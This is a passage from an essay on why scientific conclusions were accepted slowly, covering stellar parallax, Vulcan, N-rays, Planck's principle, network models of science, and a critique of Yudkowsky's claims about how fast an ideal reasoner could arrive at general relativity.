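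star's diameter / diameter of the Earth's orbit = star's apparent width / its parallax shift

A middling star appeared to be 65 arcseconds wide. If the Earth moved, a star that shifted by at most 60 arcseconds had to be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit, or about 240 times as wide as the Sun by Tycho's estimate. If the Earth stood still, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be smaller than the Sun. The German astronomer Christoph Rothmann, who supported Copernicus, replied that even stars of that size were insignificant compared with an infinite God, but this did not persuade Tycho.

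Tycho also had a rival system, in which the Sun circled the Earth while the other planets circled the Sun. It gave the same apparent motions of the Sun, Moon and planets as Copernicus's, and Galileo's later discovery that Venus has phases like the Moon's fitted both. Telescopes showed smaller stars but could also have detected smaller shifts, so the ratio of star size to detectable shift stayed about the same and the problem of the stars remained. *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019) notes that Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus in 1651 and counted star sizes among the few decisive ones.

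By the optics of his day, Galileo's own measurements were also evidence against the theory he defended. He found that the star Mizar is two stars, 15 arcseconds apart. By assuming that both were as large as the Sun, he could estimate their distances from their apparent widths. Graney, in *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax*, calculates that on these figures the gap between them should have changed by several arcminutes during the year if the Earth orbited the Sun, but it did not change.

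Observers mistook the disc they saw for the body of the star. Stars are so far away that they are practically points, and the disc comes from light spreading in the eye or telescope. Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster, and saw the stars vanish all at once. The Moon moves against the stars by about half an arcsecond each second, so a star 65 arcseconds wide should have taken about two minutes to disappear. In principle, someone in Tycho's time could have made the same test by eye with a bright star at the Moon's dark edge. It seems nobody thought to, which makes this part of the delay a limit of inference. Astronomers learned of Horrocks's observation soon after 1651, and by the early eighteenth century Edmond Halley was calling the apparent sizes an "Optick Fallacy".

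Direct evidence of the Earth's motion first came from an apparent slant in starlight rather than from parallax. In 1725 Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley began measuring a star that passes almost overhead in London. *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (2012) describes how Bradley found a yearly displacement of about 20 arcseconds that did not match parallax. He realised that starlight seems to slant towards a moving observer, as rain does towards a runner. The size of the slant implied that light travels about 10,000 times as fast as the Earth. Any parallax was too small for him to see, which put the star more than 400,000 astronomical units away. *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) quotes his admission that opponents of Copernicus "have still room on that Account", since they could deny both that the Earth moves and that light takes time to travel.

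Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838, for the star 61 Cygni. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, reanalysed his data and reproduced his result of 0.314 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.020. The modern value is 0.286. Astronomers had reason to be wary of such claims, because a long run of earlier ones had been false (*The History of Astrometry*, 2012). Wilhelm Struve's work on the star Vega shows how easily a measurement could go wrong. His first value, in 1837, was almost exactly right by luck, and he doubled it when he had more data.

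The roughly 2,100 years from Aristarchus to Bessel overstate the delay in accepting the Earth's motion. Aristarchus had only an idea and a reply to one objection, which is far less than sufficient evidence, and astronomers accepted the Earth's motion long before Bessel. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, left no plausible way for a huge Sun to circle a small Earth, and most specialists were convinced well before Bradley's discovery became familiar. The false belief about star sizes probably delayed support for the theory by several decades, from Tycho's argument to Horrocks's test.

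### Neptune and Vulcan

A successful inference can also mislead people. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Some wondered whether gravity behaved differently so far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier was partly lucky, because he had put the planet about 20% too far from the Sun but in the right direction.

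In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit turns faster than the pull of the known planets can explain, by 43 arcseconds a century according to later measurements. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then told him he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for half a century, but it did not exist. Einstein explained the anomaly with general relativity in 1915.

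The argument for Vulcan resembled the one for Neptune but was weaker from the start. A dim planet beyond Uranus could easily have escaped notice, but one inside Mercury's orbit should have regularly crossed the Sun's face, where people had been watching sunspots through telescopes since about 1610. Still, after Neptune was found, it was sensible to look for Vulcan before trying other explanations.

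The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued from this pair in 2026 that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which research programmes will keep predicting new things and which will need constant repairs. A Newtonian who failed to find Vulcan could blame a weak telescope, then a cloud of dust, then a faulty instrument. Each step was reasonable, because finding the dust would have been a triumph. Patel also pointed out that in 1543 Copernicus's model was neither more accurate nor simpler than the ancient one it replaced. He concluded that science needs people who stubbornly keep unpromising ideas alive. He also concluded that developers can't easily train AI systems to make great conceptual advances, because judging one may take decades.

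But astronomers could adjust their belief in Vulcan, and the time they gave it, without a final verdict. Suppose that in 1860 the odds were 4 to 1 that Vulcan existed, and that each serious search had a 50% chance of finding the planet if it did. Every failure halves the odds. After five failures they are 1 to 8, and after ten they are 1 to 256. An observatory can give the search less telescope time each year, while a few enthusiasts continue with modest resources.

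This reply works less well for another of Patel's examples. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was about 35.5, and better measurements gave 35.46, still far from a whole number. Prout's supporters blamed impurities, but no chemical process removed them. By the usual rules, the odds on his idea should have fallen with each failed attempt. Almost a century later, physicists found that Prout had been nearly right, because chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave alike in chemical reactions. Chemists could not have discovered this by updating their odds, because the true explanation was not among those they were considering. Patel's pessimism is therefore best justified where nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, and exaggerated where people can calculate how likely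 a search was to succeed.

### Premature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, Stent called a discovery premature if "simple logical steps" could not link it to what scientists already accepted. His example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary traits from one strain of bacteria to another. Many biochemists then believed that DNA repeated the same four units monotonously, so they could not see how it might carry information. Some suspected that a trace of protein in Avery's samples was responsible.

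Stent's account usefully separates not understanding a result from disliking its author, but his own example, Avery's paper, is doubtful. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff switched his laboratory to studying DNA after reading it. Within a few years he had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, which contradicted the belief that had made Avery's result hard to accept. Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, nine years after Avery's paper. Avery's result did not go unrecognised, since it changed the work of a leading laboratory, even if most biologists took longer to see its importance.

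The criterion is also hard to apply before the outcome is known, because it doesn't define which steps count as simple. Swanson's three steps were simple, and nobody had taken them. Wegener used one short argument to connect drift to isostasy, which geologists already accepted, but most American geologists still rejected drift. If "simple" means only that contemporaries would have taken the step, the theory restates that the evidence was neglected without explaining why.

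Stent also thought scientists were right to ignore premature claims, because otherwise false leads would overwhelm them, according to the publisher's description of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002), a collection of essays edited by Ernest Hook. As with Lykoudis's pill, that is a better reason to disbelieve a claim than to refuse it a small, cheap test.

### The price of a lower bar

False leads can attract wide support. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new radiation, N-rays, that slightly brightened a faint spark. More than a hundred other scientists wrote about N-rays, in about 300 papers. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out, but the measurements continued as before. Each observer had judged by eye a barely visible change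 in brightness while knowing what to expect. Because the confirmations shared this source of error, together they provided little more evidence than a single confirmation.

Cold fusion followed a similar course in 1989. Two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and several laboratories reported partial confirmation within weeks. Some soon withdrew their reports after finding faults in their instruments. If scientists accepted ideas on the first few encouraging results, they would have accepted both N-rays and cold fusion.

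A simple model can show how many more false ideas scientists would accept under a lower standard. Suppose they propose 1,000 new ideas, of which 50 are true. They measure the evidence for each idea in standard errors, as in the drug trials. The evidence averages 0 for false ideas and 3 for true ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The scientists accept every idea whose evidence exceeds a fixed threshold.

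| Bar, in standard errors | True ideas accepted | True ideas left waiting | False ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 42 | 0 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 42 | 8 | 22 | 66% |
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 151 | 24% |

With the bar at 3, half of the true ideas have to wait. Historians may later write about those 25, but nobody writes about the 949 false ideas that the same bar kept out. Lowering the bar from 3 to 2 lets in 17 more true ideas and 20 more false ones, which may be worthwhile if mistakes are easy to correct. Lowering it again from 2 to 1 lets in 7 more true ideas and 129 more false ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a true idea does more than about 19 times as much good as accepting a false one does harm.

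The right bar also depends on how often a field's ideas turn out to be true. If only five of the 1,000 ideas were true, a bar of 2 would let in four true ideas and 23 false ones. Researchers who have recently seen several false alarms, as astronomers had with parallax, may reasonably ask for more evidence than those in a field with a good record.

Unlike lowering the bar, better reasoning can increase the number of true ideas accepted without letting in more false ones. Suppose somebody could get more out of the same observations, for example by noticing that two findings are independent or that an apparent disc is an illusion. If the evidence for true ideas then averaged 4 standard errors instead of 3, that person would accept 42 true ideas and about one false one with the bar still at 3. Everyone else would have to lower the bar to 2 to accept 42 true ideas, and would then also accept 22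 false ones.

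## When is slow acceptance a social failure?

Sound reasoning shortens a delay only if other scientists pay attention to it. In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber listed reasons they might not. A discovery may conflict with their theories, their ideas about proper method or their religion. The discoverer may have low standing, belong to another specialism or be much younger than the people judging the work. A rival school or a learned society may already have taken the other side. Barber's article had 173 citations by 2004, according to *resistance to scientific discovery*, a letter from the geneticist Joshua Lederberg to another scholar of the subject.

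Only some of the causes on this list are social. A conflict with accepted theory lowers the prior odds that a new claim is true, so it would slow down even a careful reader working alone. Standing, rivalry and seniority matter only because scientists judge one another.

Barber retold a story in which the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had somehow come off the manuscript, then accepted it on learning he was the author. This is close to a controlled test, because only the name changed. Still, considering the name isn't always a mistake. If eminent physicists' papers are right four times in five and unknown theorists' papers once in twenty, the odds that a paper is right are 76 times higher when the author is eminent. But a referee who can read the whole argument should need the name much less.

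### Signs of a social delay

A delay was probably social if one community accepted a conclusion while another rejected it despite having the same evidence. For example, doctors in New Zealand and Australia began giving steroids before premature births years earlier than doctors in Britain and the United States, based on the same trials. Continental drift fits less well, because many of its early supporters were geologists in the southern hemisphere who had seen for themselves the rocks that best supported the theory.

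A delay was also probably social if a field accepted an idea after its members had changed, without any new data. The physicist Max Planck thought science normally works this way. He wrote that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up". This claim is now called Planck's principle.

### Do new theories wait for funerals?

Acceptance in the best-known cases seems too fast to fit Planck's claim that new theories win because their opponents die, not because they change their minds. If careers last 40 years and scientists' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of scientists leave each year, and replacing half the profession takes 20 years. But Works in Progress' *On the Origin of Continents* says plate tectonics went from the fringe to full acceptance in ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight", and the bacterial theory of ulcers took eleven. Only about a quarter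 of the original scientists would have left in that time. However, in a field that grows by 5% a year, newcomers would make up slightly over half after ten years, so tracking whether individual scientists changed their minds would be a better test.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim that older scientists resist new ideas, using the reception of Darwin's theory in Britain. Hektoen International describes a study, apparently this one, that tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Among those who accepted evolution by 1869, age did not affect how quickly they did so. The small minority who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average than those who accepted it, which may be why later writers have cited the study both for and against Planck.

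Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year in which each began to work on the assumption that continents move. The few who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap was 23 years in 1964, and it narrowed and then reversed only after 1966, when evidence from the sea floor had made the idea respectable. Messeri's explanation is that a senior scientist with a secure reputation can risk supporting an unorthodox idea, while a young one has more to lose until opinion shifts. The early averages come from only a few people, but McCann's work on eighteenth-century chemistry fits the same pattern. The first French converts to the oxygen theory were middle-aged men close to its author, Antoine Lavoisier, and younger chemists began to convert more readily than older ones only after 1785.

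Some scientists resist a theory for life, but their field can accept it without them. Harold Jeffreys, who had calculated that Wegener's forces were too weak, still rejected moving continents when he died in 1989, about twenty years after geologists had generally accepted them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the same point about Joseph Priestley, who never accepted the oxygen theory, although most chemists did within a few years of Lavoisier properly explaining the main phenomena. Planck met less resistance than his remark suggests. His early work on heat won acceptance in little more than ten years, and Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped to bring that about, was fourteen years older than he was.

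Some evidence supports Planck's view. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports a study in which Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that scientists early in their careers were more likely to use them. But a young researcher can try out a new idea at little risk, and doing so is different from accepting that an old idea was wrong.

All the theories in these studies were eventually accepted. If senior scientists had managed to suppress a correct theory, it would not be in the sample. The studies therefore show that scientists' age seldom delayed the accepted theories by much, but they do not show how many correct theories were never accepted.

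### After a star dies

After a prominent scientist dies, researchers can look for work that was missing during the scientist's lifetime. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. For each paper on which one of these scientists was the senior author in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, which produced 3,076 small subfields. Azoulay and colleagues matched these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist had not died, and compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups.

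| Papers in the subfield after the death | Change relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of all papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter | −3%, indistinguishable from zero |

Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the drop in their output was smaller than the increase from other scientists. The total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is imprecise. Other scientists also published more after sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for.

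This result supports Planck less than it appears to. The details suggest that the barrier was to entering the subfield rather than to accepting a conclusion. If stubborn belief had held the subfield back, its existing members should have changed direction once the star was gone. Instead, the extra papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These outsiders worked on its central topics and drew on literature from elsewhere, and their papers did not generally overturn what insiders believed.

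The stars do not seem to have used positions of power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to compete with a dominant figure. Papers by outsiders and other non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations and by 4% after the death of a less cited one. The stars' allies may still have blocked some outsiders, since these papers increased by about 14% where few of the star's former co-authors had sat on funding panels but did not clearly increase where more of them had. These comparisons between stars show only correlations.

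*The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary* makes the stronger claim that an innovator's continued presence often stifles progress, and illustrates it with four historical cases. Four chosen cases can't show how often this happens. The statistical study measures a typical effect, but it covers only the life sciences, and a rise in papers and citations doesn't necessarily mean that a true conclusion had gone unaccepted.

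### When the field moves first

Established scientists may also keep to their old work because they benefit from it. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied machine learning after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet far outperformed earlier programs at recognising images and the field turned to deep learning. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in the decade before. For each year, they scored how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

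Prolific researchers and long-standing teams changed less. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a similarity score three to four points higher. After 2012, ten more points of similarity were associated with 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The citation loss was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Seniority seems to have mattered less than success, since Bao and colleagues found no good evidence that output or citations declined with the number of years since a researcher's first paper.

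The score does not measure belief. A researcher who had worked on neural networks all along would be scored as persistent, and one who fully accepted the new methods might keep using the old ones because learning the new ones takes time. The citation result is also fragile. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

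The rewards for replacing an old idea may arrive late in other fields too. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed 41 million papers and found that those that combined existing ideas in unusual ways attracted attention at once, while those that displaced a dominant idea had a more lasting influence. A scientist who needs a grant renewed in three years therefore has a reason to extend the dominant idea even while doubting it.

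### How good reasoners can agree on the wrong answer

A community can also abandon a good idea when nobody in it is stubborn, ambitious or afraid. The philosopher Kevin Zollman demonstrated this in 2007 with a model borrowed from economics:

1. Each agent, a simulated scientist, can use an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each starts with a personal probability that the new treatment is better.
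3. In every round, each agent gives some patients whichever treatment currently looks better.
4. Agents see their own results and those of the agents they are connected to, and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. The rounds continue until opinion settles.

Agents who use the old treatment learn nothing about the new one. If they all give up on the new treatment after some unlucky results, they will get no further evidence about it and never correct their mistake. Zollman found that groups whose members all saw each other's results agreed quickly but were wrong more often than groups whose members each saw only two neighbours' results.

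A simplified version shows why. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures either 60% or 40%, and that the truth is 60%. Each cure with the new treatment multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Testing goes on until even the group's most optimistic member gives up. If that person starts at about 3.4 to 1, it takes three more failures than cures to bring the odds down to even. When the group treats patients one at a time and shares every result:

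chance of ever giving up = (0.4 / 0.6)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 30%

Suppose the group splits into two halves that work separately, each with an equally optimistic member. Each half has a 30% chance of giving up, so the chance that both do is about 9%. If one half carries on, it will eventually have enough cures to persuade the other, provided they get back in touch. Splitting slows the group down, though, because each half at first learns only from its own patients.

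This result holds under fairly narrow conditions. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with a wider range of settings and found that limited communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few agents, small trials and treatments of nearly equal merit. In the simplified version, if the connected group commits to treating 100 patients before it reconsiders, the chance of giving up falls from 30% to about 1%. In practice, it would usually be better to run a larger trial than to keep scientists from reading one another's results.

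The model also lacks a good historical example. Zollman illustrated it with Palmer's 1954 study of stomach bacteria, but there is little sign that Palmer's result stopped anyone's research. The model describes a way a sound idea could disappear, but gives no estimate of how often that happens.

### Sharing results and sharing opinions

Zollman's agents share their results, but real scientists also tell one another which theory they favour. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled the two kinds of message separately. Their simulated agents compare the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. Under the phlogiston theory, a burning material gives off a substance and should lose mass. Under the oxygen theory, it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. Each agent keeps a set of predictions for each theory and a weight for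 how strongly it favours that theory.

In one experiment, eight agents observed only how much gas a burning material took up, and eight observed only its change in mass. The oxygen and phlogiston theories started with the same prediction about gas and opposite predictions about mass. When agents shared their predictions but not their preferences, the mass group came to favour oxygen and the gas group phlogiston, and they stayed divided although they kept communicating. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The mass group's view hardly changed, so the groups agreed because the gas group trusted agents with better evidence.

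Most geologists in the late 1950s were in a similar position to the gas group. They had never measured the magnetism of old rocks and could not easily judge the people who had. An outsider who gave some weight to Runcorn's change of mind, as well as to his published measurements, would have moved towards drift sooner.

Sharing opinions can also spread errors. The simulation made sharing unusually safe because one group had decisive observations, no agent exaggerated, and every agent considered the correct theory from the start. In another experiment, the signal changed from a loss of mass to a gain after 80 rounds. All the agents could see the change, but they were slow to switch because the earlier evidence still counted in their totals. Some of the lag in a real community may have the same cause, which is not a social failure.

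### The case for caution

Nobody can check everything, so relying on other people's judgement is usually rational. Suppose specialists endorse 90% of true claims in their field and 10% of false ones. An outsider who hears one endorsement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 9. A second endorsement raises the factor to 81 if that specialist tested the claim separately, but leaves it at 9 if they merely trusted the first. A consensus therefore deserves much more weight when many people have examined the question than when most of them are repeating a few. American geologists who dismissed continental drift in the 1940s often relied on textbooks by men who had only read about the rocks of the southern continents.

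A cautious majority also need not hold a community back if a minority keeps working on the alternative. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this division of labour in 1990. Suppose ten scientists can choose between two methods of solving a problem, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance, and one person is enough to pursue either method properly. If all ten choose the better method, their chance of success is 60%. If they split between the methods, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%.

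If ten scientists each chose the more promising of two methods, they would all choose the same one. Kitcher argues that a desire for credit can spread them across both. Suppose that everyone who uses a successful method shares the credit for it equally. If all ten use the more promising method, each can expect 6% of the credit for solving the problem, while a person who switches alone to the other method can expect 30%. People keep switching until seven use the first method and three use the second. The desire for credit, which is supposed to corrupt science, then produces a better result than if all ten had cared only about choosing the more promising method. But this works only if unpopular methods can get funding, and Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals.

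Stubbornness can also keep a group from losing the better treatment. In the simplified version of Zollman's model, if one member of the group is so enthusiastic that it would take ten more failures than cures to discourage them, the chance of losing the better treatment falls from 30% to under 2%. If the new treatment is actually worse, the enthusiast will need 50 patients on average to find out, compared with 15 for the moderate optimist, and about five of the 50 will miss a cure that the old treatment would have given them. Whether the benefit outweighs this harm depends on how often such enthusiasts are right. Zollman also found in 2010 that very strong opinions combined with poor communication keep people divided long after the evidence is clear.

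The philosopher Miriam Solomon applied this kind of reasoning to continental drift. In her account, geologists' opinions depended heavily on which data they had handled themselves and which they found most vivid. These individual biases spread belief and effort across both theories, so the community as a whole could be rational even if few of its members were. Some later events fit her view. The groups that measured ancient magnetism in the 1950s worked in Britain, where opinion on drift had remained divided, rather than in the United States, where most geologists had dropped the subject.

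But biases won't necessarily balance out. By the 1940s, hardly any researchers studying ulcers still considered bacteria a possible cause. Most had good reason to doubt it, and no individual was obviously at fault. The failure was collective, since the field could have spared a few people to keep testing the idea.

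## Would a superhuman reasoner have reached the conclusions earlier?

If weak reasoning caused some of these delays, a mind that reasoned far better than people would have shortened them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a strong version of this claim in essays from 2007 and 2008. He argued that scientists as a profession demand much more evidence than an ideal reasoner would need, and that Albert Einstein's theory of gravity shows how little evidence can be enough.

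In *Faster Than Science*, Yudkowsky says that academic science processes evidence very inefficiently. When intuition, prejudice or the comfort of agreeing with colleagues shifts scientists' beliefs, it takes extra evidence to shift them back. He allows that some caution is sensible, because people who can't fully trust their own reasoning should hold less extreme views than a perfect reasoner would. But he also thinks that powerful academics in many fields keep disputes going for decades after the evidence has pointed one way. His example is evolutionary psychology, a weak one because specialists still disagree about it.

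### Counting evidence in bits

Yudkowsky's argument about Einstein measures evidence in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten bits are a ratio of about 1,000. In *That Alien Message*, he gives the theoretical limit: a reasoner can't expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Singling out one of *N* equally plausible hypotheses therefore takes at least this much evidence:

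bits needed to reach even odds = log<sub>2</sub> *N*

*Einstein's Arrogance* gives the example of 100 million hypotheses, where bringing the right one to even odds takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that a wrong hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides only 20 bits, so about 100 wrong hypotheses would still pass it. Once the right one has reached even odds, another seven bits make it 99% probable. Similarly, for the 4.3 billion equations that a programmer could specify in 32 bits, raising one from its starting probability to 10% takes about 29 bits, while raising it from 10% to 90% takes about six.

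A reasoner therefore needs most of the evidence to find the right candidate and much less to confirm it. Yudkowsky infers that anyone who writes down a correct and complicated theory for good reasons probably has enough evidence to be nearly certain of it, since having just enough to make it 55% probable would be a coincidence. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the solar eclipse of 1919 contradicted his theory, he replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky uses this argument to defend Einstein's reply.

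The inference is much weaker if many people are guessing. Suppose 1,000 physicists each have about 17 bits of evidence, enough to cut 100 million theories to 1,000, and each picks one of the remaining theories at random. The chance that at least one picks the right theory is 63%. That person should have been only 0.1% sure, but later generations may mistake their confidence for insight. Yudkowsky accepts that people remember whoever got there first. He replies that the number of possible theories is too large for luck to explain Einstein's success, and that Einstein was right several times. The surviving records of Einstein's work allow a more direct check.

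### What Einstein had by 1915

General relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein found it by looking at what the known laws of physics had in common and working out which law of gravity would share those features, rather than by fitting equations to the movements of the planets. Very few equations meet all the requirements the theory had to satisfy. It had to agree with his special relativity of 1905 and conserve energy and momentum. It also had to explain why the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and to match Newton's law where gravity is weak.

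The main observation that Newton's theory could not explain was the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier had blamed on Vulcan. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, give the figures available to Einstein. The pull of the other planets turns the orbit by about 530 arcseconds a century, which left a gap of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, between theory and observation. General relativity adds:

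extra turn per orbit, in radians = 3π × *A* / (*a* × (1 − *e*²))

Here *A* is a length calculated from the Sun's mass and the speed of light, about 2.95 kilometres. Half the long axis of Mercury's orbit, *a*, is 57.9 million kilometres, and *e*, a measure of how elongated the orbit is, equals 0.206. The result is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to improve the fit.

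Yudkowsky writes that Einstein used Mercury only to check his answer, and that he made no mistakes that required further experimental evidence to correct. The first claim is wrong, and the second is only partly right. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) reports that Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated it from a draft of the theory. The draft's formula has 1.25 where the final theory's has 3, so it gives only 18 arcseconds. They looked for other effects that might supply the rest, but the effect of the Sun's rotation, for example, was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on defending the draft for more than two years.

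Errors in a calculation had also convinced Einstein that the draft treated rotation as he thought a theory of gravity should. In the autumn of 1915 he repeated the calculation and found that the draft did not. Weinstein thinks this discovery and the draft's failure to explain Mercury's orbit made him give it up. In a letter that November, Einstein listed the 18 arcseconds for Mercury among his reasons.

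Einstein's confidence was a poor guide to whether he was right. In the spring of 1915 he told a critic that he was more convinced than ever of a theory he would abandon within months. His general requirements also allowed more than one theory. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had proposed a simpler one in 1913, and physicists could not yet use observations to choose between it and Einstein's, because neither gave the right figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit.

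But Einstein needed no new observations to correct himself. In 1912 he had already considered the mathematical expression at the centre of his first paper of November 1915, and dropped it because he could not see how to recover Newton's law from it. A reasoner who made neither that mistake nor the one about rotation could probably have finished the theory about three years earlier. It is harder to say how much earlier than that the theory was possible. By the late 1880s physicists had the laws of electricity and magnetism, the mathematics of curved spaces and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so a far better reasoner might have treated general relativity as a serious candidate by then, though nobody can test that guess against the record.

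### Can a theory be supported by old evidence?

Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before Einstein explained it. The philosopher Clark Glymour used this to pose a puzzle, now called the problem of old evidence. By 1915 Einstein was certain of the observation, so for him its probability was 1 whether or not general relativity was true. That made the likelihood ratio 1, so the observation could not change the theory's odds. Yet it seems obvious that Mercury's orbit supported the theory.

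Another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, replied that physicists learned in 1915 that the theory implied the right figure, and that this discovery raised their confidence. Weinstein finds this reply reasonable but thinks the puzzle remains. A different answer is to ask how probable each theory would have made the observation if we didn't already know it. The ratio of these probabilities is the same whenever the measurement was made. The likelihood ratios used earlier for drift and ulcers work this way.

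For Mercury, the ratio depends on the rival theory. Newton's unmodified theory predicts no gap, so it fits the observation extremely poorly. A more realistic rival adds an adjustable number to Newton's theory. Suppose this version made every gap between −100 and +100 arcseconds equally probable. If the uncertainty of 5 arcseconds is a standard error, the observed 45 was about 15 times more probable under general relativity. That is about four bits of evidence, which is useful but far short of 27. Most of the evidence for general relativity must have come from the other requirements it met.

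People have good reason to distrust old evidence, because a theorist who knows the answer can design a theory to produce it. Einstein's failure in 1913 suggests he could not easily do this, since he wanted a larger figure and could not get it. But he discarded one theory partly because it gave the wrong number. Making two attempts roughly doubles the probability of a match by chance, which might halve the ratio of 15.

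Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to this example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that counting only new observations as evidence is a crutch for a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating, and that careful thinkers could tell Einstein was right before anyone tested a new prediction. They exaggerate when they write that scientists gave him no credit for Mercury. David Hilbert, a mathematician competing with Einstein to finish the theory, congratulated him the day after he submitted the result. Their argument is also stronger for the theorist than for everyone else, because other people can't see how many theories the theorist discarded, so a successful new prediction gives them information the theorist already has.

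The new prediction was that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.7 arcseconds. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised a measurement at the May 1919 eclipse, and it favoured Einstein, although Yudkowsky considers it too imprecise to have been reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait lasted eight years and held up no real progress, but the eclipse came only three and a half years after the finished theory. They don't mention that the 1913 draft predicted a bend of only 0.83 arcseconds. An earlier test would have been useful because a good measurement in 1914 could have refuted that draft a year before Einstein found his own mistakes.

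### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's best-known claim on this subject goes much further. *That Alien Message* is mostly a story about a world full of Einsteins, who receive images from another universe encoded in flickering stars and need only a few pictures to work out much of its physics. From this he concludes that a perfect reasoner watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it would not necessarily prefer it to Newton's theory. The story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it, since Yudkowsky decided how much his characters could infer.

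A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that a video of a falling apple isn't enough to establish even Newton's law of gravity. The video would fit many simpler theories, such as that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's law, the reasoner would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies outside the picture. Filming two apples would not help, because at half a metre apart they attract each other with a force of less than 3 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each of them several billion times harder. Measuring such a weak attraction takes purpose-built equipment, such as the delicate balance and 160-kilogram ball that Henry Cavendish used. A longer video would add little, because after the first few dozen frames each new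 frame mostly repeats the others.

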